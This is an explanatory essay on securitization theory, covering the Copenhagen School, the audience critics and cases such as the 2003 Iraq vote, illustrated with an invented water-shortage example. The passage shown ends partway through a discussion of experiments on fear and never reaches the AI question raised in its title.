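# Securitization theory: how officials turn issues into security threats, and whether AI is following the same path

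## What it means to make an issue a matter of security

Securitization theory is a theory in international relations about how an issue comes to count as a threat to survival, and what governments can then do that they could not do before. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver began developing it in the late 1980s. He worked on it at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute with the British scholar Barry Buzan and other colleagues, now known as the Copenhagen School. The literature has since grown large, and a 2023 review by Baele and Jalea, *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory*, covered 171 papers from 15 major journals.

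"Securitization" has an unrelated meaning in finance. A bank that securitizes its mortgages pools them and sells investors tradable claims on the repayments, called "securities". In international relations, to securitize an issue is to make it a security issue, in the sense of "national security". Buzan and Hansen, in *The Evolution of International Security Studies* (2009), a history of the field by one of the school's founders and one of its critics, note that the school kept "investment securities" out of its subject.

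### The dispute over widening security

For most of the Cold War, security scholars studied war, especially nuclear war. Pressure to broaden the field grew from the 1970s. In 1982 an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme assumed that global poverty and environmental damage were among the main threats to international security, along with nuclear war. A year later Buzan's book *People, States and Fear* proposed adding economic, political and ecological security to military security.

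Also in 1983, the American scholar Richard Ullman published an article that is often credited with making mainstream analysts pay attention, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The New Security Thinking* (1998). Ullman defined a threat to national security as anything that could drastically and fairly quickly lower the quality of life of a state's inhabitants, or significantly narrow the choices open to its government or to private people and firms within it. Because this definition is not limited to military threats, a severe drought or an oil embargo might qualify.

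Scholars who wanted to count more kinds of threat as security issues became known as "wideners". "Deepeners" wanted to protect more than the state, for example individual people or humanity as a whole. The appeal of a broader definition was partly practical. Defence gets money and urgent attention, so someone campaigning about soil or rivers has a reason to borrow its vocabulary.

The best-known traditionalist reply came in 1991 from Stephen Walt, an American scholar who defined the field as the study of "the threat, use, and control of military force". Walt agreed that non-military problems deserved sustained attention, but he argued that by the wideners' logic, child abuse and recessions could also count as threats to security. A field that broad, he said, would lose its coherence and make the problems harder to solve. In 1998 the Carnegie Endowment review named Ullman as the most notable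 of the wideners who had since narrowed or withdrawn their proposals.

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver took neither side. He accepted that economic or political pressure could overturn a state's political order as thoroughly as an invasion could. But he objected that the wideners had adopted two premises from the people they were attacking: that security is a real condition that exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better. He observed that their books were full of phrases like "not only" and "more than", which to him showed that they were applying the old idea of security to more subjects without offering a new one. Because of that idea's history, speaking of security still suggests an enemy, a defence and a state in charge of it.

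He considered what this would do to the environment. Most pollution is unintentional, whereas security thinking developed around conflicts between opponents who intend harm. The security label invites centralized action by the state, which is often a poor way to deal with environmental problems, especially global ones. It also encourages people to look for culprits abroad and overlook the damage their own country does. Although Buzan was interested in new kinds of security, he leaned towards treating the environment as part of economics. He thought making producers and consumers account for environmental costs might do more good than giving the state emergency powers.

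Wæver had a different worry about migration. Anyone who argues about whether immigrants "really" threaten a nation can either tell frightened people that they are mistaken or help make the threat official. He wanted a way to study how immigration becomes a security matter without doing either.

He asked what happens when somebody calls an issue a security problem, rather than which issues are security problems. He wanted to know who does this and why, when they succeed or fail, and whether others can keep an issue off the security agenda or take it off again. His short answer was that a government that calls something a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it.

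### The basic terms, and one water shortage

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998) turned this question into a framework that researchers could apply to almost any issue. Its vocabulary is probably easiest to understand through an invented case.

In a hypothetical dry country, farmers have always drawn water from their own wells. No ministry measures how much they use, and no party has a policy on it. The issue is non-politicized, meaning the state does not deal with it and the public does not debate it. Then the water table drops, the capital's reservoir runs low, and parliament starts to argue about meters, prices and a pipeline. The issue is now politicized, a neutral term in this theory for a matter that belongs to public policy and calls for government decisions and money. Parliament is handling it through the ordinary politics of open debate, bargaining and normal legal procedure.

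In August the prime minister says on television that the capital has sixty days of water left, that the state cannot survive without its capital, and that there is no time for the usual procedures. She asks parliament for a decree that would ban protests near reservoirs, let the army seize private wells, and stop the courts from hearing appeals until the rains come.

The prime minister is the securitizing actor, the person or body that presents an issue as a threat to survival. In principle anyone can take this role, so a hydrologist or a farmers' union could have made the same claim, but according to the 1998 book the usual actors are "political leaders, bureaucracies, governments, lobbyists, and pressure groups". The referent object is whatever the actor says is in danger and has a right to survive. Here it is the state, with the capital as the part that will fail first.

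Her broadcast and her request are so far only a securitizing move, which succeeds only if its audience accepts it. The audience could be Parliament, which can pass the decree, and perhaps also the public, which has to put up with the soldiers. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, explains that if the audience refuses, the issue stays in ordinary politics, and if it accepts, the prime minister has securitized the water shortage. A later definition by Buzan and Wæver, quoted in Stritzel (2007), describes success as "an intersubjective understanding", meaning that members of a political community come to share the belief that something they value faces an existential threat, which makes it possible to call for urgent and exceptional action.

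The seized wells, the banned protests and the closed courts are extraordinary measures because they break or suspend rules that would otherwise bind the government. The size of a measure doesn't make it extraordinary, so a very expensive pipeline that parliament approves in the normal way is still ordinary politics.

It is less clear whether the measures must actually follow. According to one passage of the 1998 book, which Buzan and Hansen reproduce, securitization has happened once the actor has "managed to break free" of the rules. According to another, which Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) cite in *'Securitization' revisited*, the claim only has to resonate enough that such measures could be justified. Suppose parliament believes the prime minister, but heavy rain fills the reservoir before she can sign anything. Securitization seems to have happened by the second standard but not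 by the first.

Suppose instead that she signs the decree, the rains come in November, the decree lapses, and parliament goes back to arguing about prices. This return of an issue to ordinary politics is called desecuritization.

An issue can be non-politicized, politicized or securitized, and it can move along this scale in either direction. An issue's position on the scale is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Critical Legal Thinking gives the standard example of traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do. Societies largely accept these deaths, yet governments have used terrorism since 2001 to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war.

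The 1998 book also sorts security claims into five sectors by the area of life in which the danger lies. A claim about the same dry reservoir could fall into any of them.

| Sector | Typical referent object | The water shortage as a claim in that sector |
|---|---|---|
| Military | The state and its territory | A neighbour upstream is holding back the river to weaken us |
| Political | Sovereignty, the form of government, a ruling ideology | Water riots will bring down the constitution |
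| Economic | The whole economy, or one industry | Farming will collapse and take the banks with it |
| Societal | A nation, a religious community or another collective identity | The herding people of the south will cease to exist as a people |
| Environmental | The climate, an ecosystem, a species | The lake and everything that lives in it will die |

The choice of sector matters because each claim makes a different response look sensible. Troops on the border would address the military claim but would not help the lake. The societal sector is probably the least familiar of the five, and the Copenhagen School did most to develop it. In Wæver's account, a state that loses its sovereignty no longer survives as a state, and a society fears that if it loses its identity, it can no longer live as itself. But a society has no official spokesman, so anyone, including neo-Nazis, can claim to speak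 for it. Wæver thought that observers could tell only in hindsight how much backing a speaker had.

### Handling a threat and inventing one

The drought can still be real. Wæver's sentence "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so" can be misread as denying this, but it describes an issue's political status, not whether the danger exists. In the same essay, he says that a state facing a foreign army at its border needs the military strength to resist it, and that environmental threats are no less serious for being unintended. He later put the point better, in a line quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, by calling security "a quality, not of threats but of their handling".

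The original theory has no test of whether an issue deserves this handling. The analysis would be the same whether the prime minister is right about the sixty days or made the figure up to get rid of the protesters. Wæver did not regard this as an oversight, because in his view every attempt to define a people's objective security interests independently of what elites say had failed. His approach lets researchers study true and false alarms in the same terms, but it is much less helpful to a member of parliament who has to vote on the decree.

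### Five positions and what divides them

The Copenhagen School holds that calling something an existential threat is a political act (a "speech act", like making a promise) by which leaders claim special powers. It generally prefers to see issues return to ordinary politics. Critics who focus on the audience, such as Thierry Balzacq, reply that the claim achieves nothing until specific listeners accept it in specific circumstances, and that the school left both the listeners and their acceptance vague. The Paris School, associated with Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, focuses less on speeches than on security professionals such as police and border officials, whose daily patrolling, sorting and watching of people turns issues into threats without any dramatic announcement. Critics of emergency politics distrust any suspension of normal rules, and they ask how much the theory's idea of security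 owes to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when the law no longer applies. Defenders of security politics answer that some dangers do warrant extraordinary measures and that theorists should work out which ones, as Rita Floyd tries to do in her political theory of just securitization.

These labels are rough, and Balzacq and colleagues advise caution with the word "school" because researchers borrow freely from one another. Their example is Lene Hansen, who works in Copenhagen but has written a powerful critique of the Copenhagen School's focus on speech. She argues that people may never be recognized as having a security problem if they cannot safely speak for themselves or if it is dangerous for others to speak up for them.

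The underlying disagreements are easier to pin down, and several are about facts. Do public claims of danger turn an issue into a security issue, or do the routines of agencies? Who has to accept the claim, and how could a researcher tell that they had? Must treating an issue as a matter of security involve breaking normal rules, as the 1998 book argues, or can it happen through policies that break none? Do agencies exaggerate threats to keep their budgets and mandates? How often does a security issue stop being treated as one?

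The remaining disagreement is moral, because knowing exactly how the prime minister got her decree would not settle whether she should have had it.

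## The Copenhagen School: naming a threat as a claim to special powers

The Copenhagen School's argument starts from the idea that survival differs from most political goods, which can be traded off against each other. A government can accept slightly worse roads for slightly better schools and reverse that choice next year, but a state can't undo its own destruction. Wæver therefore defined a security problem as something that could undercut a state's political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions". Until someone deals with such a problem, there isn't much point in debating other issues.

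Wæver took this logic from war, and in particular from Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian military theorist. Clausewitz held that going to war is a political decision, but that a state at war has to fight by war's own rules. Those rules push each side to use all its strength, because a side that holds back fights less well and may lose its political aim too. In Wæver's reading, the contest of wills is what matters, because a state must either resist or stop counting as sovereign. Armies have usually been the strongest means of forcing that test, but he regarded this as a coincidence, so he accepted that economic pressure could be a security problem too.

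If survival comes before everything else, it also comes before the rules, so whoever is responsible for survival can claim to be free of them. Wæver quoted Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "whosoever has right to the End, has right to the Means". Hobbes also made the sovereign the judge of what the dangers are, so the same ruler names the threat and is freed from the rules because of it. Wæver compared challenging such a ruler to playing a game against someone who can change the rules at any moment. He thought that rulers could easily abuse this power for their own ends and that there was no easy way to prevent it.

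He concluded from this that calling something a security problem is an act. A minister who says that a drought threatens the state's survival may be describing the drought correctly, but she is also claiming a right to special powers. Two ministers could agree on every figure about the reservoir and still disagree about whether to call the drought a security problem, because whether the courts stay open may depend on that choice.

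Wæver was describing what people claim when they speak of security on behalf of a state, namely that a threat to survival justifies "any means". He was not endorsing that inference, which is rather weak, since an ordinary law might deal with a mortal danger well enough.

This gave the school an answer to Walt's complaint that a wider field would lose its coherence. Any subject can become a security issue, but only through one narrow kind of claim. A recession would qualify if a government presented it as a threat to survival; otherwise it would remain an economic problem. In remarks published by Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, Buzan added that military matters were not intrinsically security matters either, so the theory can exclude some things that traditionalists would count as security issues.

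### What a speaker does in saying something

Wæver borrowed the idea that speech can be action from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose lectures appeared in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. Austin pointed out that people use some sentences to do something rather than to describe it. His examples, which Critical Legal Thinking repeats, include saying "I do" at a wedding and naming a ship. Such a sentence can succeed or fail, but it makes no sense to ask whether it is true.

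Austin called the requirements for a speech act to succeed "felicity conditions", and Vuori (2025) lists them in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*. There must be an accepted procedure with an accepted effect, and the right people must carry it out correctly and completely in the right circumstances. They should also have the thoughts and intentions that the procedure calls for, and act on them afterwards. Austin gave the example of a man who smashes a bottle against a new ship and declares that he names it the *Mr. Stalin*. The naming fails because nobody had chosen him to do it.

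Austin also separated what a speaker does in saying something, which he called the illocutionary act, from what the speaker brings about by saying it, which he called the perlocutionary act. Suppose a dinner guest says, "I promise to be there by eight." In saying this, he makes a promise and takes on an obligation. By saying it, he may also reassure his host, but he is under the obligation whether or not she believes him.

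The same distinction applies to the prime minister's broadcast about the sixty days of water. In making it, she warns the country, promises to protect it and claims the right to seize wells. By making it, she may frighten viewers, empty the shops of bottled water or gain a few points in the polls. Vuori argues that researchers need different methods for the two. They can work out the illocutionary act from her words and the shared conventions behind them, but to learn the broadcast's effects, they have to study what people then felt and did.

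Wæver cared mostly about the illocutionary act, partly because an act is performed by somebody who could have chosen otherwise. If researchers treat securitization as the product of social causes, nobody in particular is responsible for it. He also wanted to allow for a speaker creating a situation that nothing beforehand made inevitable. In a line that Vuori quotes, he wrote that a speech act has the "potential to break the ordinary".

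The 1998 book made this harder to maintain, because it also required an audience to accept the claim. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, describes a change of emphasis from the speech act producing security in 1995 to speaker and audience producing it together in 1998, with the speech act as one part of the process. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, found both ideas on a single page of the book, which describes securitization as building a shared understanding and then locates the act in the utterance itself.

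Wæver's comparisons have the same problem. He likened speaking of security to naming a ship and also to making a bet. The person chosen to name a ship can do so whether or not the crowd likes the name, but a bet requires someone to accept it. The 1995 essay mostly treats speaking of security like naming a ship, while the 1998 book mostly treats it like making a bet. Stritzel concluded that these were two different theories, which seems right.

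### What makes a claim more likely to work

Some securitizing moves obviously have better prospects than others. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde named three "facilitating conditions", which Stritzel reproduces.

One is that the speaker follows the grammar of security. The claim needs a plot with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a possible way out. In her broadcast, the prime minister says that the state cannot outlive its capital, that the water will run out in sixty days, and that the decree can save the state. If she had said that water was getting scarcer and that everyone should think about it, she would have started an ordinary debate. Each sector also has its own dialect, so a speaker defending a nation talks about identity, and one defending a lake talks about sustainability.

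The speaker's authority also matters, but it need not come from public office. Some people are, in the book's words, "generally accepted voices of security". A respected hydrologist can't send soldiers to the wells, but she may be more convincing about the sixty days than any politician.

The remaining condition concerns the threat itself, which is easier to present as a danger if people already associate it with danger, as they do with tanks or polluted water. Footage of a cracked lake bed on the evening news would help the prime minister, but it would not securitize anything by itself, since a country can know about a dry lake for years and do nothing.

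Austin's felicity conditions inspired this list, but an act misfires if a felicity condition fails, whereas facilitating conditions only make success more or less likely. Vuori suggests calling facilitating conditions "factors" to avoid confusing the two. Stritzel objects that talking about likelihood introduces causes, which are hard to reconcile with Wæver's insistence that the act is open and undetermined. McDonald thinks the book describes these conditions in so little detail that they remain outside the theory, and that it never explains why a particular threat resonates with a particular community.

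McDonald seems right, because a researcher who already knows that a move succeeded will nearly always find a condition on such a loose list that helped it. Vuori's defence is that no general theory could do much better, because what gives a speaker authority in one political system may count for little in another, and whoever applies the theory has to fill in the details. That's reasonable, but it means the theory is much better at describing successful moves than at predicting them.

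### When nobody needs to make the speech

Securitization does not require a dramatic speech every time. If it did, it would hardly cover armies, the most obvious security institutions. Few defence ministers go on television each year to warn of invasion, yet they usually get much of the money they ask for.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde dealt with this by distinguishing ad hoc securitization from institutionalized securitization. When a threat lasts or keeps coming back, states set up permanent bureaucracies, budgets and procedures to meet it, with the sense of urgency built in. The book's main example is defence, and its other is the dikes in the Netherlands, much of which lies below sea level. When a Dutch official says "dikes", the word already implies that the matter is urgent and comes first, so nobody has to make the argument again. They expected that if someone kept questioning such a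 budget, officials would eventually repeat the old argument about survival, probably with irritation.

They explained secrecy in a similar way. The "black programs" of the United States are military projects that the published budget does not itemize, so officials do not defend each one in public. The book still treats them as a very clear case of security logic. In a democracy, somebody must at some point have argued in public that certain matters could be kept out of the normal accounts, and officials have relied on that argument ever since.

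The idea that an old, half-forgotten argument can justify today's routines fills an embarrassing gap in the theory. But it may also make it difficult for researchers to show that the routines still continue because of that argument, and not because people are employed to carry them out.

The dikes are also a disputed example. *How High is High Enough?*, a historical article, examines the Delta Committee, which planned how to protect the Netherlands after the storm surge of 1953. It treats the committee's work as desecuritization, in which experts proposed measures to prevent another disaster and so allowed the country to return to normal. It also argues that scholars often miss the political role of such experts because the subject matter is economics or physics. The same flood defences can therefore serve as an example of a permanent security issue and of an issue leaving security politics.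 The dikes qualify as institutionalized securitization if the term means lasting priority, but if it means continued exemption from normal rules, someone would have to show which rules the Dutch water engineers were exempt from.

### 1989 as a speech act that failed

Wæver developed his theory while studying Cold War Europe and applied it most ambitiously to the collapse of communist rule in 1989.

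In his account, the governments of Central and Eastern Europe had tied public order to the survival of the whole system, so someone in power could turn a strike or an unauthorized meeting into a threat to the state by calling it one. Western governments thought of security mainly in military terms because they were confident that their societies would hold together. Eastern governments feared their own populations and extended the concept to economic pressure and almost any contact with the West. Reformers had to keep their demands modest enough that rulers would not invoke "security" against them.

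Wæver acknowledged that this system depended on more than words. He wrote that a government facing unrest needs a strong enough repressive apparatus, an inner group united enough to use it, and enough legitimacy to avoid provoking even more opposition. If all else failed, these regimes could rely on "friends with tanks", meaning the Soviet Union.

Wæver argued that the new factor in the 1989 collapse was the regimes' loss of support within the elite. Many people explained the collapse by the dismal economies of the 1980s. He thought economic failure was necessary but not sufficient, because the regimes had long lacked popular legitimacy without falling. In earlier crises, the party had sacrificed the old leader, and a new one had called for the restoration of order. It hardly mattered whether insiders believed the new leader, because they fell into line behind whoever spoke from the position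 at the centre. In 1989 nobody wanted to take that position and call for order.

Wæver had nearly predicted this. Early that year he wrote that "the most interesting about a speech act is that it might fail". If a ruler declares a threat to survival and the declaration doesn't work, the ruler may lose general authority as well as the particular fight. Wæver admitted that he had not drawn the obvious conclusion and that the events surprised him. He noted that for a while afterwards it was extremely difficult for anyone in Europe to justify a policy by appealing to security.

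Wæver's reading is clever, and it explains why governments with large police forces gave up so quickly, which the economic account does not. A simpler explanation is that the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev had made it fairly clear that it would not send tanks this time, which gave officials good reason to lose their nerve. On that view, the leaders' silence was a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. Wæver's essay does not really separate the two explanations, and doing so would require evidence about what party leaders were thinking that autumn.

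It is also odd to call something a failed speech act if nobody performed it. Romania fits the label better, because Nicolae Ceaușescu's government did declare a national state of emergency in December 1989, and the army changed sides the same day. China, in the same year, looks more like the older pattern that Wæver described. The leadership declared martial law and removed the party's general secretary, and the army obeyed. Both cases support his point that the outcome depends on whether the inner circle stays united. They also suggest that the army is the most important part of that circle.

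### Must rules really be broken?

In all these examples, the speaker wants to escape a rule. The 1998 book has two standards of success and leaves unclear whether the speaker must actually escape it. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, points to another passage, according to which the actor will "typically", but not always, override rules.

Floyd's most charitable reading is that an issue is securitized once the audience accepts the claim, and that the securitization "succeeds" only when extraordinary measures follow. She still rejects the requirement for extraordinary measures, mainly because it doesn't match what governments do. Researchers have found officials treating migration, climate change, terrorism, HIV/AIDS and the European Union's borders as security matters without adopting exceptional policies. Even in an emergency, the government of a liberal democracy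 seldom sets the law aside. More often, parliament passes a new law defining what the government may do. Floyd counts such new laws and powers as exceptional, along with the use of existing emergency laws or security agencies on a new kind of problem. She counts measures that were already possible under non-emergency law as ordinary, and thinks many security policies are of this sort.

She also sees a contradiction in the theory. Its founders called it "radically constructivist regarding security", meaning that security is whatever people make it through their actions. Yet they also held that a policy must break a rule to count as security policy, even if the people making it already treat it as one.

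Floyd proposes a different test for securitization. An actor must identify a threat that justifies a response. That actor, or someone under the actor's instructions, must then change what they do, and the actor must justify the change by pointing to the threat. The measures can be ordinary, the threat doesn't have to be existential, and no audience has to approve. But it matters who acts. If a government calls a political group a threat and an independent militia starts killing the group's members without instructions, Floyd says that the militia has committed a crime and that the killings don't count as securitization by the government.

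Suppose the prime minister gives her speech about the sixty days but never asks for a decree. She rations water under a drought law that has been in force for years and sends police to guard the pumping stations, which they were already allowed to do. She has securitized the water shortage by Floyd's test but not by the rule-breaking standard, because all her measures were allowed under existing rules.

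The founders and their allies reply that a theory of security must provide a way to identify what counts as security. *Security* had promised a method for distinguishing securitization from politicization, and without rule-breaking it is not obvious how the two would differ. When another critic, Jef Huysmans, described security as an accumulation of small routine measures, Wæver asked how Huysmans could know that these measures were security at all. Michael Williams, a scholar sympathetic to the school, raised a similar problem with a proposal to count new policies as evidence of successful securitization. He asked whether a minor change in regulations would be enough if officials used the word "security".

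Floyd answers that the overlap with politicization is a problem only for scholars who think they understand security better than the people who practise it. In 1946 the US Congress set up the national school lunch programme "as a measure of national security", after wartime draft boards had rejected many malnourished young men. Congress had identified a danger, acted on it and given it as the reason, so the law seems to count as securitization by Floyd's test, though by the rule-breaking standard it was an ordinary welfare law despite its security language.

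Floyd could accept this result, since it is useful to know that Congress thought of children's meals in this way. Her test is probably better for finding out how far ideas about security shape policy, because the older standard would miss most of what democracies do. But Wæver was originally concerned that leaders gain special powers by naming a threat. To study that, a researcher still has to find out which rules the leader escaped, which Floyd's test does not require.

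## The audience critics: a threat claim needs acceptance

Floyd's test leaves out the audience. Most other critics complained instead that the Copenhagen School made securitization depend on the audience but hardly described it. The 1998 book describes the audience only as whoever the actor is trying to convince, and Balzacq and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to assess in practice whether a claim has gained the "resonance" the book requires. Wæver himself conceded that "audience" needed "a better definition and probably differentiation".

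In January 2019, for example, President Donald Trump used his first televised address from the Oval Office to warn of a security crisis at the border with Mexico and ask for $5.7 billion to build a barrier. About 40 million people watched. McGillen's doctoral thesis, *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies* (2021), cites a poll in which 51% of Americans agreed that there was an escalating security crisis and 49% thought that politicians had mainly manufactured it. In the same poll, 49% favoured the barrier and 51% opposed it. Congress gave Trump only a fraction of the money, so he declared a national emergency and took more from military budgets. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed their resolution.

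Whether Trump securitized the border depends on which audience had to accept his claim, and the 1998 book offers no way to choose one. About half of the public accepted the claim, and Congress rejected it. The officials who moved the money accepted it, at least in the sense that they did what he told them to do.

In a study of trafficking in Central Asia, Nicole Jackson suggested treating a change of policy as the sign that an audience has accepted a threat claim. Balzacq and colleagues object that policies can change a little or a lot. I am more troubled by the circularity. If the measures themselves prove acceptance, nobody could discover a measure that the audience had refused, and Trump's barrier looks very much like one.

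The need for an audience's acceptance also fits badly with the school's older idea that speaking of security is itself the act. McDonald thought the school would have to play down either the power of the utterance or the claim that security is a shared understanding.

### Securitization as persuasion

In an influential 2005 article, Thierry Balzacq treated securitization as a strategic attempt to persuade an audience. On this view, the prime minister's broadcast is more like a lawyer's speech to a jury than like the naming of a ship. In Vuori's summary, success depends on the context, the audience's "psycho-cultural disposition", and the power that the speaker and listeners each have.

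The water shortage shows what each of these adds. The prime minister's sixty days sound more plausible in August, when the reservoir is low, than in a wet March. Her listeners may be more inclined to believe her if they remember a famine than if they remember the last government inventing an emergency to get through an election. She can get an hour of television time, but a small party in her coalition may be able to force her from office. Balzacq thought that a competent speaker takes all this into account and waits until people are ready to recognize the threat.

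This explains why the same words work in one place and fail in another, which the original theory struggled to do. But like the school's list of facilitating conditions, it is easy to abuse once a researcher knows that the broadcast worked. Vuori warns of circular reasoning, in which scholars construct the "context" to suit the explanation they need. The obvious remedy is to establish what the audience thought before the speech, but case studies written years later can seldom do that.

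Balzacq also noticed that leaders look for two kinds of support. Wertman and Kaunert (2022), in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, describe his example of a government preparing for war. The government wants moral support from the public, but it needs formal support from the institution that can legally authorize the war. Balzacq thought a state could go to war without the UN Security Council's support but not without its own legislature's.

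### Parliament, the public and the invasion of Iraq

Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, applied this distinction to Britain's decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He argues that in the stage of identification, the public can help establish that something is a security issue. In the stage of mobilization, parliament decides whether the issue warrants the extraordinary means the government wants, and Roe considers its support more crucial than the public's.

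As Balzacq and colleagues summarize the case, Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to get the public's moral support but secured parliament's formal agreement. The House of Commons backed him on 18 March 2003 by 412 votes to 149, and the invasion of Iraq began two days later. If that is right, the case shows that a government can go to war without the public behind it, although a single case can't show that a government always needs parliament.

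The evidence about the public is less clear, however. The LSE blog article *British political identity and Iraq* argues that Blair's case succeeded with the public as well as with MPs. Blair had worried that opinion was "fragile" and proposed to "re-order our story and message" around the nature of the Iraqi regime. By the time of the debate, MPs most often understood Iraq in terms of its lack of democracy. Both accounts could be partly right, because British polls swung towards the war in the week it began. But then much of the moral support came after the formal support, which fits poorly with a theory in which the public identifies the threat before parliament mobilizes against it.

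Parliament's vote on the war was also unusual, because under British law ministers could go to war without one. According to *Resort To Persuasive Authority* (2006), a study of the legal arguments about the war, no earlier government had put its intention to go to war before Parliament for debate. In his speech that day, which LabourList republished as *This is a tough choice, but it is also a stark one* (2016), Blair told MPs it was right that they should "debate this issue and pass judgment". James Strong's book *Public Opinion, Legitimacy and Tony Blair's War in Iraq* argues that Blair felt forced to offer MPs this veto. In doing so, he helped to create an audience that could refuse a later prime minister. David Cameron followed the precedent ten years later and lost a vote on military action in Syria, the first such defeat for a government since 1782.

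Wertman and Kaunert try to explain this by distinguishing two reasons an audience can matter. A legal audience matters because the state's rules give it a say, and a political audience matters because the people involved believe its support is necessary. Wertman and Kaunert treat the British parliament as an institution that gives formal support, but in 2003 it probably fit their political category better.

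Their scheme does apply beyond parliaments. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, King Fahd of Saudi Arabia wanted American troops to protect his kingdom, but first had to obtain a fatwa, a religious ruling, from the clerical establishment. A researcher who looked only for a legislative vote would have missed the clerics' approval.

Balzacq and colleagues recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the one that ultimately empowers somebody to act. A practical way to find it is to ask what would have happened if each group had refused. Huge crowds marched through London against the Iraq war in February 2003, and the government went ahead anyway. If the Commons had voted no, Blair would have found it very hard to send the troops. This test requires some guesswork, but it is much better than treating everyone who heard the speech as the audience.

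### Four settings and three streams

Other critics thought even two audiences were too few. Mark Salter, a political scientist at the University of Ottawa, borrowed from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied social life as theatre. Salter distinguished popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings. Each has its own rules about who may speak and what counts as a good argument, so a claim may succeed in one and fail in another. A preacher's warning about moral decay can persuade the public but would not persuade a conference of engineers. Salter thought the case about Iraq's weapons changed as it moved between settings, with officials removing uncertainty from their reports to convince politicians, and politicians removing more to convince the public.

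His main case was the Canadian Air Transport Security Authority, which the government created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to screen airline passengers. Few people objected at the time. A few years later, the agency asked for access to intelligence, more freedom in how it screened passengers, and a role in counter-terrorism.

It met a different response in each setting. An expert panel and the transport minister, whom Salter placed in the elite setting, accepted that terrorism was a serious threat but refused the new powers. The auditor-general's staff, in the technocratic setting, declined to consider whether the agency's mandate should change. Academics at workshops on risk doubted that anybody could calculate the risk of terrorism well enough to manage it. The public seemed to expect more of the agency than the law allowed. When a journalist repeatedly walked into restricted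 areas of Montreal's airport, people blamed the agency, although it wasn't responsible for the places where he got in.

The most useful part of this study may be how Salter measured success. He asked separately how far people still debated the issue as ordinary politics, whether they accepted the threat, whether they accepted the proposed solution, and whether the agency got new powers. Asking only whether "the audience accepted" would have given a misleading answer, because in Canada the officials who mattered accepted the threat but rejected the powers.

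The four settings are harder to apply. Wertman and Kaunert recount Salter's later study of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme for searching large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The defence secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee supported it, but the Senate rejected it in 2003. Salter counted the Senate as the popular audience. Senators are elected, but they are also among the most elite politicians, and they could stop the programme because they helped control its budget. Their constitutional power seems to explain the result better than the setting does.

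Balzacq and colleagues also complain that Salter never connects his settings, which makes it difficult to follow a policy from one to the next. Sarah Léonard and Christian Kaunert tried to fix this with a model by the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how ideas become government policy. Kingdon described three streams of activity, which have to come together before much changes. Léonard and Kaunert gave each stream its own audience:

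| Stream | What happens in it | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Officials decide that a condition needs attention | Other decision-makers |
| Policy | Specialists work out possible responses | Experts and technocrats, who want evidence that a proposal is workable |
| Politics | Public mood, campaigns and elections favour or block a proposal | Decision-makers and the general public |

They used it to explain why Britain failed in 2003 to win support for processing asylum seekers in centres outside the European Union. The government failed to persuade its own political elite, its asylum specialists, other European governments, or much of the European public. This is a strange case to choose, because when every audience refuses, nobody can tell whose refusal mattered.

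Wertman and Kaunert call the multiplication of audiences a "bottomless pit". They have a point, since no leader can win over everyone, and researchers who keep adding audiences still have to identify which ones are essential. But the critics were right that there is rarely just one audience. Listing the audiences is a reasonable way to start, provided the researcher then asks who could have stopped the measure.

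### What studies of audiences have found

Adam Côté's *Agents without agency* (2016) is a meta-synthesis of 32 empirical studies, meaning that it compares and reinterprets their findings. Côté asked who the audience was in each study and how it took part. He found that audiences were active and helped to determine what a community came to regard as a security issue, whereas in the theory they mostly wait to be convinced. He concluded that the theory had turned them into "agents without agency".

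This is fairly good evidence that audiences do more than accept or refuse. The Canadian minister, for example, accepted the threat but not the remedy. The evidence is weaker on what makes a move succeed. McGillen complains that securitization scholars mostly choose successful cases, and combining many such cases doesn't correct the bias. If audiences were just as active when moves failed, their activity wouldn't explain success.

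Experiments can avoid that problem because the researcher decides who hears which claim. Baele and Thomson (2017), in *An Experimental Agenda for Securitization Theory*, urged the field to run more of them. One of their examples was the claim that people must feel an emotion before they perceive a threat. This may be true, but a single case study cannot establish it. *Security through numbers* (2017), an early experiment by Baele and two other colleagues, examined whether numerical arguments make a threat more convincing.

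McGillen ran four online experiments, mostly about fear. The first used an article that presented corruption abroad as a security threat to the United States, a subject few participants were likely to have firm opinions on. The other three used climate change.

| Participants | What differed between the groups | What McGillen measured | Average results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 833, after exclusions | After the same warning about corruption, one group read that the US could reduce the threat and the other read that this would be difficult | Perceived threat, from 0 to 10 | 6.7 with a hopeful ending, 5.9 with a discouraging one |
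| 300 | A climate article about deaths, a climate article about property and prosperity, or a neutral text | Death-related words in a word-completion task | 1.56, 1.57 and 1.54 |
| 300 | The same three texts | Dogmatism | 77, 77 and 79 |
| 200 climate sceptics | Participants wrote about their own death or about public shame, then read the same climate article | Perceived threat, from 0 to 10 | 2.9 after writing about death, 2.1 after writing about shame |

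In the first experiment, both groups read the same description of the danger, but the people who then read about a solution thought the threat was greater and felt less manipulated by the article. The difference in perceived threat was modest but not trivial, at a little under 0.4 standard deviations. This gives some support to the Copenhagen School's idea that a security claim needs a possible way out as well as a danger. If the prime minister says only that the capital is running dry, people may think she is exaggerating. They may take the shortage more seriously if she also has a plausible plan.

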